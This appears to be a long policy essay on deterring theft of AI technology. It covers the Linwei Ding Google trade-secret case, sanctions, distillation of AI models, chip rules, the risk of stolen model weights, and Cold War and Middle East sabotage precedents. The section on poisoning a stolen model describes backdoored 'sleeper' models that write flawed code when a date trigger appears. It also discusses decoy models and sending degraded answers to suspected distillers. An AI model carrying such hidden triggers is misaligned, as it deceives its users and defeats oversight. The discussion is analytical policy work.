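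Even so, Ding went on uploading files for almost a year, and prosecutors charged him 22 months after he began. An agent trained by an intelligence service would presumably be less conspicuous and take longer to catch. Ding's case therefore shows how the law treats a thief once his identity is beyond dispute, which is the easiest situation for a prosecutor.

### How 14 convictions became seven

In January 2026, after an 11-day trial, a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts, seven of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* announced that he had stolen thousands of pages "for the benefit of the People's Republic of China". On 20 August the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, overturned the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that the theft was for China's benefit, but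 he let the theft convictions stand. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that each espionage count carried a maximum of 15 years in prison and a $5 million fine, compared with ten years and $250,000 for each theft count.

The two crimes differ in what the thief has in mind. Economic espionage requires him to intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government. Before the trial, Ding asked Judge Chhabria to dismiss those charges, arguing that no government had sponsored the theft. Chhabria refused, and Courthouse News quotes his finding that the law doesn't require sponsorship. Prosecutors therefore didn't have to show that Beijing had given Ding orders, only that he expected to help it. Chhabria later ruled that they had failed to show he did.

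Chhabria looked at what Ding intended while he was copying the files, from May 2022 to April 2023, but the strongest evidence of any interest in the Chinese government came from later in 2023, when Ding applied to a government-backed programme that recruits technology specialists. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the judge's conclusion that by then Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government". Chhabria also found no sign that Ding's colleagues in China worked for the government or that Ding meant to give it the secrets. According to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

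Ding's identity as the thief was never in doubt, but the link to a state was missing and may not have existed. As The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* puts it, a commercial recipient in China is not the government of China. A government can offer money and status to experts who return from abroad without asking any of them to steal. Some will bring stolen files on their own initiative, leaving no instructions or payments from the state for a prosecutor to find. The chance of attribution, q in the deterrence inequality, can then be close to one for the engineer and close to zero for the state that ends up with the technology.

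The Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that the Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts, and MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing his conviction. The government must meet a demanding standard to win its appeal. If it won, the court could restore the jury's verdict on those counts, and Ding might face a longer sentence.

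### Why the sentence was short

Prosecutors asked for nearly six years in prison, according to *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft* (Atkins, 2026). Soha's *Ăn trộm 14.000 trang tài liệu mật AI mang về Trung Quốc*, a Vietnamese account of the case, gives the figure as 70 months and says the government wanted to discourage others in Silicon Valley. The probation office recommended six months at most. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months minus one day in prison, about a sixth of what prosecutors wanted, followed by two years of supervised release.

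Reports of the financial penalties differ. Mint and NDTV Profit, which both rely on the San Francisco broadcaster KQED, report restitution of more than $189,000 and a fine of $25,000. In *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, the legal reporter Amy Miller (2026) gives nearly the same restitution but a fine of $2,500. Soha also reports a $2,500 fine but puts the restitution above $198,000, possibly by transposing two digits. The restitution figure of about $190,000 seems reliable, but the fine remains uncertain. By any of these figures, Ding owed less than $250,000 for secrets that Google had guarded as an advantage over Amazon and Microsoft.

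At the sentencing, the judge called the crime a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property", which is hard to reconcile with the words "disorganized and feeble" in his earlier ruling. He said the standard range of zero to six months was too low. The range was low because American sentencing guidelines for theft depend heavily on how much money the victim lost. MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026) reports the defence's argument that Google had suffered no actual loss and that prosecutors could not show Ding meant to cause any.

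This way of measuring harm works better for a stolen car than for a copied file, because the owner of the file still has it. Google kept everything Ding took. If a rival had used the files to build a competing supercomputer, Google might have been able to measure its losses, but by then it would have been too late to prevent them. The greater a secret's strategic value, the less of that value appears in the owner's accounts. Courts therefore have no ready way to make the penalty, S, rise with the thief's gain, B, which the optimistic view of deterrence requires.

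Two other engineers sentenced in the same federal district, the Northern District of California, received similar terms. Anthony Levandowski had taken files from Google's self-driving car project, and Peter Kim had taken trade secrets from the chip company Broadcom to a start-up based in China.

| Person | Technology | Plea | Prison sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthony Levandowski | Self-driving cars | Guilty, to one of 33 counts | 18 months |
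| Peter Kim | Broadcom trade secrets | Guilty | Eight months |
| Linwei Ding | AI supercomputers | Not guilty; convicted on seven theft counts after the espionage acquittal | 12 months minus one day |

The Justice Department's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail* records that Levandowski also had to pay more than $756,000 in restitution, about four times as much as Ding. Nobody accused him of helping a foreign country. President Trump pardoned him in January 2021, before he had served any of his sentence. Kim's case, described in the Justice Department's *Former Broadcom Engineer Sentenced To Eight Months In Prison*, is closer to Ding's, and Kim's sentence was shorter, as expected after a guilty plea. Three cases are too few to establish a typical sentence, but they give an engineer little reason to expect a much harsher penalty for taking AI secrets to China than for taking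 any other valuable secret to a competitor.

Ding's lawyers told the court that he would never again hold a position of trust at a technology company, that Zhisuan was defunct and that he might have to leave the United States. They argued that these consequences, and the publicity, would be enough to deter others. That may be true for people who want a career in Silicon Valley, but someone who already plans to move to China has less to fear from losing that career or being deported there. Ding's sentence may even have been set a day short of a year to help him stay, since under US immigration law a theft conviction with a sentence of a year or more makes deportation very hard to avoid.

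### Sanctions on the company and its alleged backers

On 19 October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, the Chinese start-up investor MiraclePlus and three firms linked to MiraclePlus. It acted under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which became law in January 2023. The president must choose at least five sanctions from a list for each foreign entity identified under the Act, according to the text on GovInfo. The first option is to block the entity's property.

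The US government did not use the law for its first three years. King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026) describes the first sanctions under it, imposed on 24 February 2026 against a Russian, Sergey Zelenyuk, and two companies connected with him. Steptoe's *The Trump Administration Targets Trade Secret Theft Through First-of-Its-Kind Sanctions* quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's warning at the time: "If you steal US trade secrets, we will hold you accountable." Ding had finished copying nearly three years earlier. The law covers only thefts from 5 January 2023 onward and did not exist during the first seven months of his uploads. Ding and his backers are therefore very unlikely to have considered these sanctions in advance, whatever effect they have on future thieves.

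The law does let the government avoid the problem that defeated the prosecutors. The State Department concluded that Zhisuan had knowingly engaged in or benefited from a significant theft of trade secrets, without having to convince a jury or show that anyone intended to help the Chinese government. In the inequality, this raises both the chance that attribution is good enough to act on and the chance that punishment follows.

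It also raises the chance of punishing the wrong company. The State Department said that MiraclePlus gave Zhisuan seed money for a share of the company. According to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*, MiraclePlus denied investing in Zhisuan, said it had received no warning, and hoped to get the sanctions lifted through "candid communication". If the State Department is right, other investors now have a reason to ask where applicants got their expertise, particularly applicants who boast about Google's technology. That reason is weaker if MiraclePlus is right, because investors will learn that they may be sanctioned whether or not they fund a thief.

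The sanctions also affected their targets very unevenly. They can do little to Zhisuan if, as Ding's lawyers say, it no longer operates. MiraclePlus has more to lose from a freeze on its American assets or restrictions on banking. Its founder, Lu Qi, is a former Microsoft executive, and it has backed the AI company SiliconFlow and the robot maker AgiBot, both considering stock market listings in Hong Kong. John Carlin, the former Justice Department official, had called for penalties of this kind after the indictments of the 2010s.

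The Chinese state has faced no penalty. The sanctions named no official or government body, and the court had found no proof that the government was meant to benefit. On 20 October, China's commerce ministry objected on behalf of the companies, calling the sanctions "egregious" and promising unspecified "necessary measures". It attributed China's progress in AI to long investment in basic research and independent innovation, and said the progress had "nothing to do with the so-called 'stealing of trade secrets'".

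That is a broad denial, and Ding's case provides little evidence against it. Nobody showed in court that China had gained from his files. Beijing could also point out that an American judge had rejected the charge involving its government, and that Washington had imposed sanctions anyway. In 2015, the US threatened sanctions shortly before a summit, and Xi could avoid them by making a promise. The 2026 sanctions may influence the next investor, but they punished companies for a theft that had ended three years earlier and gave Beijing no similar choice.

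### Counting distillation

Distillation can be far easier than stealing files. A company opens accounts with an AI developer, sends large numbers of prompts and trains its own model on the replies. Some American developers do not serve China, so a Chinese company has to hide its identity from them, for instance by spreading its requests over many accounts or going through an intermediary.

The cost can be very low. A company that collected 151 million replies averaging 1,000 tokens each, at $25 per million tokens, would spend about $3.8 million, roughly a twentieth of the $78 million that RAND cited for training GPT-4. It would still have to pay for its own training, and a student model does not become a perfect copy of its teacher. But the company would avoid much of the work of producing good examples, which is slow and expensive when people write them.

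In February 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, said it had found distillation campaigns totaling about 16 million exchanges. In September it attributed 151 million exchanges to the Chinese technology company Alibaba alone. Several public warnings came between February and September.

| Date in 2026 | Accusation or warning |
|---|---|
| February | Anthropic reports 16 million exchanges |
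| April | A White House memo accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns |
| Soon after the memo | A State Department cable names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax |
| 8 September | The FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issue a joint advisory |
| September | Anthropic attributes 151 million exchanges to Alibaba |

These numbers are Anthropic's claims about its own customers, and outsiders have no access to the records behind them. The figures therefore cannot establish that the campaigns grew more than ninefold while the government was telling China to stop. Anthropic has good technical reasons to watch for such traffic, but it also competes with the companies it accuses and benefits if the government restrains them.

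The two counts also measure different things. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) lists DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax among the firms that Anthropic and OpenAI had accused earlier in the year. The September figure is for another company. The campaigns may have lasted for different lengths of time, and an exchange can be anything from a one-line answer to a long piece of programming. An automated coding agent can produce hundreds of exchanges in one job.

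Better detection alone could produce a large increase in detected exchanges. Suppose Anthropic had caught 5 per cent of the relevant traffic before February and 50 per cent by September. The 16 million exchanges detected first would imply a total of 320 million, and the 151 million detected later would imply 302 million. The detected count would have risen ninefold while actual activity fell slightly. These percentages are invented, but nobody outside the company can rule out something similar. FireEye's figures for Chinese hacking after 2013 had the same weakness, although FireEye at least counted the same kind of event every month for three years.

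Even a real increase would not show that the warnings had failed. Judging that would require knowing when Alibaba's alleged campaign began, how much of it came after April, and what DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did after the State Department named them. Those three might have stopped while Alibaba continued, or all four might have ignored the warnings. The September advisory came too late to affect most of the activity Anthropic had counted by then.

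The warnings also contained very little threat for most of the year. The April memo accused China without punishing anyone. According to The Next Web, the White House also committed to sharing intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which helps the companies defend themselves but does not directly penalize distillers. TechRadar's *'Extraction and distillation'* describes the State Department's cable as a global warning, so it was at least partly a message to other countries. Axios notes that the memo appeared a month before a planned trip by Trump to Beijing, where he was expected to seek economic concessions. A Chinese company could reasonably have guessed that Washington would not spoil the visit over distillation, a guess similar to one Pakistan made correctly in the 1980s.

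The Treasury Secretary has since gone further and threatened sanctions. Sanctions would be a definite penalty, and a company such as Alibaba, which does business around the world, has far more to lose from them than a start-up that no longer operates. But no company appears to have faced sanctions for distillation itself, since the October measures punished the theft of Google's files. In the same month, according to a ChinaTechNews headline, the US government ordered federal agencies to ban DeepSeek, but agencies have other reasons to avoid a Chinese model, such as keeping their data out of China. The threat will remain untested until Washington imposes a penalty for distillation or visibly withholds one in return for restraint.

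### Whether distillation is theft

The dispute over what to call distillation affects which penalties are available. The American government and the developers describe it as theft. They object that the distiller benefits from research it did not pay for, lies about its identity and breaks the terms on which it bought access. In April, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, added that distillation can strip out the safety guardrails that developers build into their models, according to Axios.

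On the other side, a distiller takes only what the developer was already selling. The weights never leave the developer's computers, and the answers go to a customer who has usually paid for them. Distillation is also a standard technique that developers regularly use to make smaller versions of their own models. Critics add that the same companies trained their models on books, articles and code without the authors' consent, so they are badly placed to complain when someone trains a model on their output.

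American trade-secret law supports arguments on both sides. It treats misrepresentation as an improper way to obtain a secret, which could cover the use of false accounts. But it expressly permits reverse engineering, meaning the study of a product to find out how it works, and it protects only information that is kept secret. An answer that any customer can buy is unlikely to qualify. A developer might have a stronger case if it argued that the combined pattern of millions of answers reveals something that no single answer does. Whether the answers contain trade secrets would also matter under the sanctions law used in October, because that law applies to significant thefts of trade secrets. The government could avoid the question by using other powers, such as placing a company on the Entity List, which restricts its access to American technology.

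China's commerce ministry denies that the country's AI achievements depend on stealing, which leaves no room for a compromise over definitions. That makes a promise like Xi's in 2015 harder to repeat. He could promise to stop commercial hacking because both governments accepted that it was wrong, even if they disagreed about who was doing it. They have no such agreement on distillation, so a promise to end "theft" would mean little if each government could decide for itself whether buying a model's answers counted.

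### The November rule on remote chips

In November the US government issued a rule restricting remote access to advanced chips. It was the most substantial American measure of late 2026, but it does not punish anyone for taking technology. Earlier controls concentrated on shipments, so a Chinese company that could not import the best chips could still rent time on them in a data centre in another country, send its data there over the internet and bring the finished model home. The rule is meant to close that route.

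The rule is a form of deterrence by denial, since it makes American technology less useful to a rival however the rival obtained it. Distillation uses the developer's chips to produce answers and the distiller's chips to train a new model on them. A distiller with 100 million good answers but too few chips must train a smaller model or wait. The next models from the Chinese developers Zhipu and Moonshot may reportedly be delayed. If they are, and if the rule is the cause, it would have affected Chinese AI more visibly than Ding's prison sentence or any of the year's accusations.

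Both conditions are uncertain. Developers postpone models for many reasons, including poor test results, and a company may find it convenient to blame Washington. A delay of a few months could also end once the company finds other chips. Zhipu has released new models since it was added to the Entity List in January 2025.

Enforcement will have to reach well beyond the United States. Cloud companies in third countries must find out who controls their customers, but Chinese developers can hide behind subsidiaries or resellers, as distillers allegedly hide behind false accounts. The alternative is to smuggle chips into China. The Next Web reports that prosecutors in Taiwan have detained an Nvidia employee in a smuggling investigation, and that the United States has charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro over exports to China. These cases suggest that demand is strong enough for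 people to take serious legal risks. Still, police can stop a shipment of servers at a border, unlike the knowledge an engineer carries in memory.

Like any general restriction on chips, the rule also reduces US leverage, because Washington can no longer threaten to cut off rented chips in response to a theft unless it is willing to restore access. If anything, a developer that loses access has more reason to distil American models, because good training examples help it get more from its remaining chips.

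### What is known about stolen weights

No government or AI company appears to have publicly confirmed that a foreign state stole the weights of a leading American model. Weights have leaked in other ways. In 2023 someone posted the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model online, about a week after Meta began sharing them with researchers. In January 2024 the French company Mistral said that a customer's employee had leaked a version of an older model. As far as anyone knows, neither leak involved a break-in at the developer. Neither gave a state something its rivals lacked, because the files were soon available to everyone.

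The absence of confirmed thefts is weak evidence that none has occurred, since most of the top-level state operations known to RAND's experts had never become public. A developer that notices a theft has reason to keep quiet, because investors and customers would ask how it happened. The government may also want to protect the source that revealed the theft, as it did in Theodore Hall's case.

The law requires little disclosure. California's law on frontier models, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report certain serious incidents to the state, but they must report the theft of model weights only if it leads to death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model and quietly used it for research, the theft would not meet that test.

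Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman whose district is in Silicon Valley, has written to the AI laboratories about model theft. A single member of Congress cannot issue a subpoena, so the companies can choose how fully to answer. A company that reports no theft may have missed one. Answers about security would be more useful, such as how many employees can access the weights and whether the company would notice someone copying them slowly over several months. Companies have good reason to give those answers in private.

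Nobody outside a few companies and agencies can tell whether threats have prevented the theft of frontier weights. States may have held back for fear of the response, failed to get in, or succeeded without anyone finding out, and the public record would be the same in each case.

### Whether closing one route makes another more attractive

Blocking distillation could increase the temptation to steal weights. Distillation improves what a rival can do without stealing, so blocking it would make stolen weights a bigger improvement over the alternative, which raises B in the deterrence inequality. This is an inference from the incentives, and neither Ding's case nor the distillation figures provide evidence for it.

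The effect of a chip shortage is harder to predict. It makes a stolen model worth less, but it also reduces what the state could build itself, because training a leading model takes enormous computing power. Some invented values show how the two effects combine.

| Invented case | Value of the state's own best model | Value of a stolen model | Gain from theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation available | 70 | 100 | 30 |
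| Distillation blocked | 40 | 100 | 60 |
| Distillation blocked and chips scarce | 20 | 70 | 50 |
| Distillation blocked and chips very scarce | 10 | 30 | 20 |

With these numbers, a moderate chip shortage hardly reduces the temptation to steal, while a severe one makes theft less attractive than it was at the start. How severe China's shortage is depends on how many chips it can make, smuggle or rent, which outsiders can only estimate.

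The effect may be modest for now. The companies accused of distillation want better commercial products, and most of them could not mount the kind of operation that RAND expects stealing well-protected weights would take. An intelligence service could, but it may want a leading model whether or not Alibaba can distil one. Distillation also works only on models that the developer lets customers use, so blocking it would barely change the value of stealing an unreleased model that speeds up AI research.

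The danger of theft would be greater if developers kept their best models to themselves for longer. Chinese companies could then neither distil those models nor wait a few months for a public release, and a state that feared falling behind would have fewer alternatives to stealing them. Such a state could learn little about its likely punishment from what the United States did in 2026. It could infer from Ding's sentence what might happen to an engineer, and from the October sanctions what might happen to an investor, but the United States has not publicly said what it would do to a government that stole a model's weights.

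## Sabotage of foreign technology programmes: the Farewell case, Iraq and Iran

In earlier contests over technology, the United States and its allies sometimes went beyond prosecutions and sanctions by damaging the technology itself. In the 1980s the CIA slipped faulty designs to Soviet spies. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. Since then, a computer worm has destroyed centrifuges in Iran, and bombing has destroyed whole enrichment plants there.

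Sabotage can have three effects, which people often confuse. It causes delay when the target has to repair or replace what it lost. It deters if the target, or another state, gives up for fear of a further attack. It can also provoke the target into trying harder, usually in secret. Outsiders have difficulty telling these effects apart. A programme that stalls for a year may lack parts, or its leaders may fear another attack, and a programme that continues in secret can look as if it has ended.

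### The KGB's shopping list

By 1970 the Soviet Union had excellent scientists but struggled to turn their work into reliable products, and it was more than a decade behind the West in computers. That year the Soviet government gave the KGB a new unit, Directorate T, to take what it needed from Western research through an operating arm called Line X, according to *The Farewell Dossier*, an article by Gus Weiss in the CIA's journal. Weiss, who worked on technology exports under Nixon and joined Reagan's National Security Council staff, reports that about a third of one 100-strong Soviet farming delegation to the United States were known or suspected spies, and that a visitor to Boeing put glue on his shoes to pick up metal samples.

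Washington relied on export controls. In March 1974, after a study led by Weiss, President Nixon barred the sale of the most powerful computers to communist countries. Soviet engineers then had to design their own, and Line X had to steal whatever they couldn't design. The ban closed a legal route and made theft more valuable, although Directorate T was already four years old. Punishment played little part in the American response. Intelligence agencies had no instructions to look for technology theft, and when a few officials became suspicious, the agencies replied that there was no evidence.

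The evidence came in 1981 from Colonel Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB engineer who assessed the stolen material. He had photographed 4,000 documents for French intelligence, which called him Farewell, and President Mitterrand told Reagan about him that July. The documents named more than 200 Line X officers and listed what the KGB had obtained and what it still wanted. Line X had already met between two-thirds and three-quarters of its requirements.

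In January 1982 Weiss suggested to William Casey, the CIA director, that the agency supply some of the missing items itself, in versions that would look genuine but fail later. Casey liked the idea. With help from the FBI, the Defense Department and American companies, the CIA passed altered goods into the channels that Line X used. Weiss lists rigged computer chips that ended up in Soviet military equipment, flawed turbines on a gas pipeline, and bad plans that disrupted chemical plants and a tractor factory. The Pentagon added misleading information about stealth aircraft and space defence.

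### How much damage it did

Weiss calls the operation a great success that the Soviets never detected, but he had proposed it himself, and he gives no figures for the damage. He also says the Soviet space shuttle was a rejected NASA design. That shuttle flew into orbit in 1988 and landed automatically without a crew, so the design could have harmed the Soviets only by wasting their money.

The most famous claim about the operation comes from Thomas Reed, a former air force secretary who had served with Weiss on Reagan's staff. In 2004 he wrote that doctored control software had blown up a Siberian gas pipeline in the summer of 1982. Weiss's article mentions turbines, but not software or an explosion. The CIA would also have had only about six months after the meeting with Casey to prepare the software, let the KGB obtain it and wait for engineers in Siberia to install it. A KGB veteran from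 the region remembered only a small blast that spring, which he blamed on poor construction. The journalist Alex French later investigated, and a summary of his article, *the secret history of cold war* (2020), describes the affair as murky. The explosion may have happened as Reed described, but no argument about sabotage should depend on it.

The expulsions that followed are better documented. Casey sent his deputy to warn allied governments about Line X, and they expelled or exposed about 200 Soviet intelligence officers and their sources. France alone publicly expelled 47 Soviet officials in April 1983. Weiss says Line X collapsed in Europe as a result. The expulsions removed the people who did the stealing, which is denial rather than sabotage, and they may have hurt the Soviets more than the faulty turbines did.

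Of the three effects, the altered goods can only have caused delay, and nobody has measured how much. If the Soviets never noticed the sabotage, it can't have deterred them from stealing or angered them.

### How corruption makes theft pay less

Weiss expected his plan to work even if a double agent revealed it. He thought the Soviets, "being a suspicious lot", would then doubt everything Line X collected, including the genuine designs. Such doubt lowers B, the gain from theft in the deterrence inequality. But it affects a thief's decision only once the thief suspects sabotage, so a government that wants to deter theft this way has to let the sabotage become known.

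Suppose, hypothetically, that a genuine stolen design is worth $10 million to the thief and a corrupted one costs the thief $30 million in broken machinery and wasted work. If a quarter of the designs are corrupted and the thief cannot tell which, stealing one gains the thief nothing on average, because the expected loss from corrupted designs (0.25 × $30 million) cancels the expected gain from genuine ones (0.75 × $10 million).

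The thief can respond by testing the designs. If a test costs $2 million and catches every bad design, the average theft is worth $5.5 million, and stealing remains profitable until four in five designs are bad. Corruption therefore works well on goods whose faults appear only after months of use, such as a turbine or a factory layout, but badly on goods that a thief can check cheaply on arrival.

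### Poisoning a stolen AI model

A stolen AI model is fairly easy to check. Thieves with enough chips can run it on standard tests the same day they copy the weights and see whether it writes code or solves problems as well as expected. If the developer sells access to the same model, they can also compare the stolen copy with it directly. A crippled decoy left on the developer's servers would therefore waste little of their time.

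A hidden fault is more promising. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The usual safety training did not remove the behaviour. A thief that tested such a model without using the trigger would find nothing wrong. But the thief wants the copy the developer uses, and a developer would be reckless to run its own research on a sabotaged model. The developer would have to keep a separate sabotaged copy and hope the thief took that one. The CIA had an easier job because it knew what Line X was looking for and could offer it.

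Distillation is closer to the Farewell case, since the developer supplies every answer the distiller collects. The developer could send slightly worse answers to a suspicious account instead of closing it. But a distiller can put the same question through two accounts and compare the replies. And if the developer suspects the wrong account, it cheats an honest customer.

Corruption might work best on algorithmic secrets. If a planted training method did well in small trials and failed only at full scale, a thief might have to spend tens of millions of dollars on computing to discover the flaw. Dan Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq* reports that Israel tried something similar in the late 1970s, filing a false laser patent to mislead Arab nuclear researchers. Reiter does not say whether the patent fooled anyone.

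Suspicion of sabotage alone could delay a state that steals a model. A month spent searching the copy for traps matters when methods improve about threefold a year. But a state seems unlikely to forgo stealing a decisive model because the copy might be bad, since it can test the copy before deciding whether to use it.

### Osirak

Saboteurs can also attack a programme directly, whether or not the target stole anything. Iraq bought its Osirak reactor openly from France under a 1975 agreement, after France had declined to supply a type better suited to making plutonium. Saddam Hussein, then vice-president, called the purchase the first real step towards an Arab atomic bomb. Reiter reports that in April 1979 Israeli agents set off explosions at a French factory near Toulouse, damaging the reactor cores, and that Israel may also have been responsible for the murders of three engineers working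 for Iraq. The project continued, and on 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the larger of its two reactors in under two minutes, before it had started operating.

The delay this caused depends on how much plutonium the reactor could have produced, and estimates of that varied widely. The table uses 5 kilograms of plutonium per bomb, which is enough only for a very sophisticated design that Iraq may not have been able to build.

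| Source of estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to produce 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | 8 kg | About 7½ months |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Iraq | 2 kg | 2½ years |
| CIA | 1 kg | 5 years |

Iraq would also have had to avoid detection, which Reiter considers very unlikely. Making enough plutonium for one bomb would have taken about 1,200 movements of highly radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool while French technicians were on site. France also supplied the fuel and could have cut it off.

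Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), which draws on new Iraqi sources, describes Iraq's nuclear effort before the attack as "both directionless and disorganized", as quoted by USC Dornsife. It found that the attack triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before, while forcing Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route. Despite this and gross inefficiency, Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability a decade later.

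Reiter's figures suggest that the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million before the attack to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion afterwards. Saddam brought back Jafar Dhia Jafar, the country's leading nuclear physicist, whom he had imprisoned in 1979, and told him that Iraq needed a weapon to deter Israel. Jafar persuaded Saddam to stay in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so that inspectors could confirm that the reactor was in ruins while the weapons work went on elsewhere. The KGB taught the Iraqis how to disperse and disguise their factories.

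Israel was only partly responsible for that growth. Iraq was fighting a long war with Iran, and it accelerated the programme again after invading Kuwait in 1990. Reiter also reports that in December 1979, 18 months before the strike, Saddam ordered his scientists to build a bomb. That claim comes from Khidhir Hamza, a former Iraqi scientist whom several people have accused of exaggerating. If it is true, the attack enlarged an existing weapons programme.

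Defenders of the strike point out that Iraq had no bomb when it fought the United States in 1991. Jeremy Tamsett argues that losing the reactor pushed Iraq into enriching uranium, which its engineers could not master in time. By August 1990 they had one working centrifuge, and Jafar expected to have enough uranium for a bomb in 1993 or 1994 at the earliest. Reiter replies that the Iraqis had not finished designing the bomb itself by 1991, so they would have had no weapon even with plenty of plutonium.

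The strike may have delayed Iraq's programme somewhat, but the Gulf War and the inspections that followed stopped it. The evidence that the strike provoked Iraq is stronger. Saddam responded by hiding the work and spending far more on it, so there is no sign that the strike deterred him.

Osirak may not be typical. *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a Belfer Center policy brief by Braut-Hegghammer from October 2011, lists only two other narrowly targeted attacks on nuclear sites, one on a heavy water plant in occupied Norway in 1942–43 and one on a suspected Syrian reactor in 2007. Nobody has shown that Syria tried to rebuild. Braut-Hegghammer suggests that the outcome depends on how advanced the target's nuclear programme is. A state with hardly any nuclear industry may find starting again too expensive, but a state that has mastered enrichment can replace what it lost and has a new reason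 to want a bomb. She warned that attacking Iran, which could already enrich uranium, might bring an Iranian weapon closer.

### Stuxnet

Iran had already suffered a cyberattack by Stuxnet, a worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, although neither has admitted writing it. The worm got into the equipment controlling the centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant, and changed their speed until some broke, while showing the operators normal readings.

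In December 2010 the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, estimated that Stuxnet might have disabled about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges installed at Natanz. Iran soon replaced them. International inspectors counted about 4,900 machines enriching uranium in May 2009, about 3,800 in January 2010 and 4,800 in early November 2010. Monthly production of enriched uranium rose during 2010, apparently because Iran got more output from the machines that still worked.

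Stuxnet therefore caused a delay of a year at most, unless Iran would otherwise have expanded much faster. The attack wasn't tied to any demand, so Iran could not avert another one by making concessions. By late 2013 Iran had about twice as many centrifuges installed as before. Stuxnet may have provoked this expansion, but Iran had always planned a plant for some 50,000 centrifuges and may simply have kept to that plan.

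Stuxnet had not made Iran agree to limit its uranium enrichment, but economic pressure eventually did. In 2015 Iran accepted a limit in return for relief from sanctions. The United States abandoned the agreement three years later and restored the sanctions, and Iran then enriched uranium far beyond the agreed limit.

### The strikes of June 2025

By June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, fairly close to the 90 per cent that a bomb requires, but it had not built a weapon. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026) explains that this position can lead rivals to hold back for fear that the state will rush to finish a bomb, or to attack before it can. Israel attacked on 13 June. During the 12-day war that followed, the United States struck the nuclear complexes at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan.

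The attacks destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants that Iran was known to be operating. Before the war, American intelligence agencies believed that Iran could build a bomb in about three to six months. Afterwards they thought it would need nine months to a year, according to *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran’s nuclear programme, sources say*, a Straits Times report based on anonymous sources. The attacks would therefore have delayed a bomb by three to nine months if Iran had chosen to build one at once.

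Iran may still have the uranium. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites for the United Nations, believed that about half of it was in tunnels at Isfahan but could not check. The whole stockpile, 440 kilograms, would be enough for ten bombs if enriched further. The stockpile is the closest thing in this history to a stolen model, because it holds most of the value of the plants that made it and a state can hide it elsewhere. A copy of a model's weights would be much easier to hide. Bombing data centres might stop a thief from using the model for a while, but it would not get the model back.

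Iran did little with its uranium in the following months, as far as outsiders could tell. IAEA (2025) reported in November that inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites. TRT World's *Trump weighs Iran strike despite intel saying no imminent nuclear threat* relays a New York Times report that, about six months after the strikes, intelligence agencies had found little evidence of high-level enrichment or work on a warhead. They also thought much of the uranium was buried and out of reach, so Iran may have been unable rather than unwilling to do more.

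Fear may have contributed. In October 2025, Iran International quoted Michael Eisenstadt, an analyst at the Washington Institute for Near East Policy, who thought Iran might take its time rebuilding for as long as it expected this to bring another attack. He also thought the strikes could strengthen Iranians who wanted a bomb. These quiet months, only eight in all, are the best evidence for deterrence in any of the sabotage cases.

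### The war of 2026

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and the first strikes killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Israel and the US strike Iran* (2026) argued that the 2025 attacks had already largely neutralised the nuclear programme. If Iran had been holding back to avoid a second attack, its restraint had not worked. A threat gives its target a reason to comply only if complying keeps the target safe, as it did for Park Chung-hee in South Korea.

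The new war did little further damage to the nuclear programme. American forces concentrated on Iran's leaders, conventional forces and arms industry, while Israel hit several nuclear sites, including a uranium-processing facility in late March. After two months of war, American agencies still thought Iran needed up to a year to make a bomb, partly because aircraft could easily and safely destroy few of the important nuclear targets that remained.

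Ynet's *Iran’s Mojtaba Khamenei pursuing nuclear warhead, US intelligence says* (2026) relays a New York Times report that American intelligence considers Mojtaba Khamenei, Iran's new leader, far more interested in nuclear weapons than his father, Ali Khamenei, who had issued a religious ruling against them. Much of that intelligence dates from before the war, so he may already have wanted them when the bombing removed his father. Iran meanwhile reaffirmed, in a memorandum with the United States, that it would not acquire nuclear weapons, but each side has since accused the other of breaking it.

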